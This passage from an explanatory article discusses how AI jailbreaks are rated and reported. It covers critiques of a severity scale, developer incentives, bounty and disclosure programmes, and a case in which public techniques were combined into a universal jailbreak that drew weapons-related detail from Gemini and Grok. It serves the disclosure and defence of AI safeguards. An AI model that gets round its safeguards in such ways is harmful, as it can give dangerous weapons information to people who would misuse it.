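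Anthropic's scale has the same gap, because it measures how easily people could use a jailbreak but not whether they do. Software attackers ignored most published exploits and used a few heavily, so two efficiency improvements with the same rating could have very different effects. Developers of hosted models could check their logs for signs that people have adopted a new version of an attack, but outsiders cannot.

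Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale doesn't account for what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

Another objection is that developers would rate jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist testing, which gives developers a reason to understate severity. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry body to own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

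The incentive is strongest for capability gain, because a developer that finds an equally capable tool elsewhere can stop scoring at that point. An outside assessor would be most useful for checking whether the two tools are equally capable, which requires access to other companies' models but not to the developer's secrets.

### Where researchers can report an improvement

A developer can rate an improvement only after somebody reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the reporting channels in August 2026 and found them poorly suited to jailbreaks of any kind. The programmes' descriptions do not mention more efficient versions of known attacks, so the last column below is an inference from their terms.

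| Channel | Who can report | May the researcher publish? | Would an improvement qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers the company accepts | Only with the company's consent | Probably only if it made the attack universal |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing on the timing | Probably |
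| Google DeepMind's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's disclosure programmes, where they exist | Not applicable to jailbreaks | No agreed process | No |
| FLARE-AI | Researchers with a flaw to report | Through coordinated disclosure | Unclear |

The bounties pay researchers but require strict confidentiality. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither company says clearly whether a participant may warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. This is a serious problem for improvements to public attacks, which often work on several companies' models.

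Early bounty terms also favoured novelty. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal" jailbreaks, which seems to exclude a faster version of a known one. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, announced the following year, covers universal jailbreaks of filters that the company had not yet deployed. A researcher who made a narrow public attack universal might qualify, but one who made an already universal attack more efficient might not. In its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays only one person when several report the same flaw. If a company treated improved jailbreaks as duplicates, researchers would have little reason to report them.

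Anthropic's cyber programme, started after the suspension, is the best match. Researchers don't sign a confidentiality agreement and may share their findings with other affected developers. The programme pays nothing, so Anthropic has less need to decide whether a report is new enough to deserve a reward. But it covers only one field and one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic is much more restrictive about biological and chemical weapons, and attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than the size of the risk.

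The other large developers offer less to people who report jailbreaks. Google directs them to feedback buttons in its products, which do not let them describe a method or find out what happened to a report. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this lack of response, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

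FLARE-AI, an open-source tool from July 2026, may eventually provide a common way to report these attacks. Researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, built it to send reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. The centre can contact all the affected companies and agree on a publication date with them, which suits an attack that works on many models, but developers do not have to take part. The centre would also need to decide whether a more efficient way to exploit a known weakness counts as a vulnerability.

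The researcher who built a universal jailbreak from public techniques in September 2025 had to report it to developers one by one. Coordinating the reports was extremely difficult because some developers had no reporting channel and the others all had different ones. An expert biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok found extensive, usable detail on dangerous topics, though parts were incomplete or scientifically wrong. The researcher later withheld the prompt, which kept that combination of techniques from attackers but did not lead to a general fix. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues still found universal jailbreaks for newer Gemini and Grok models by combining public techniques.
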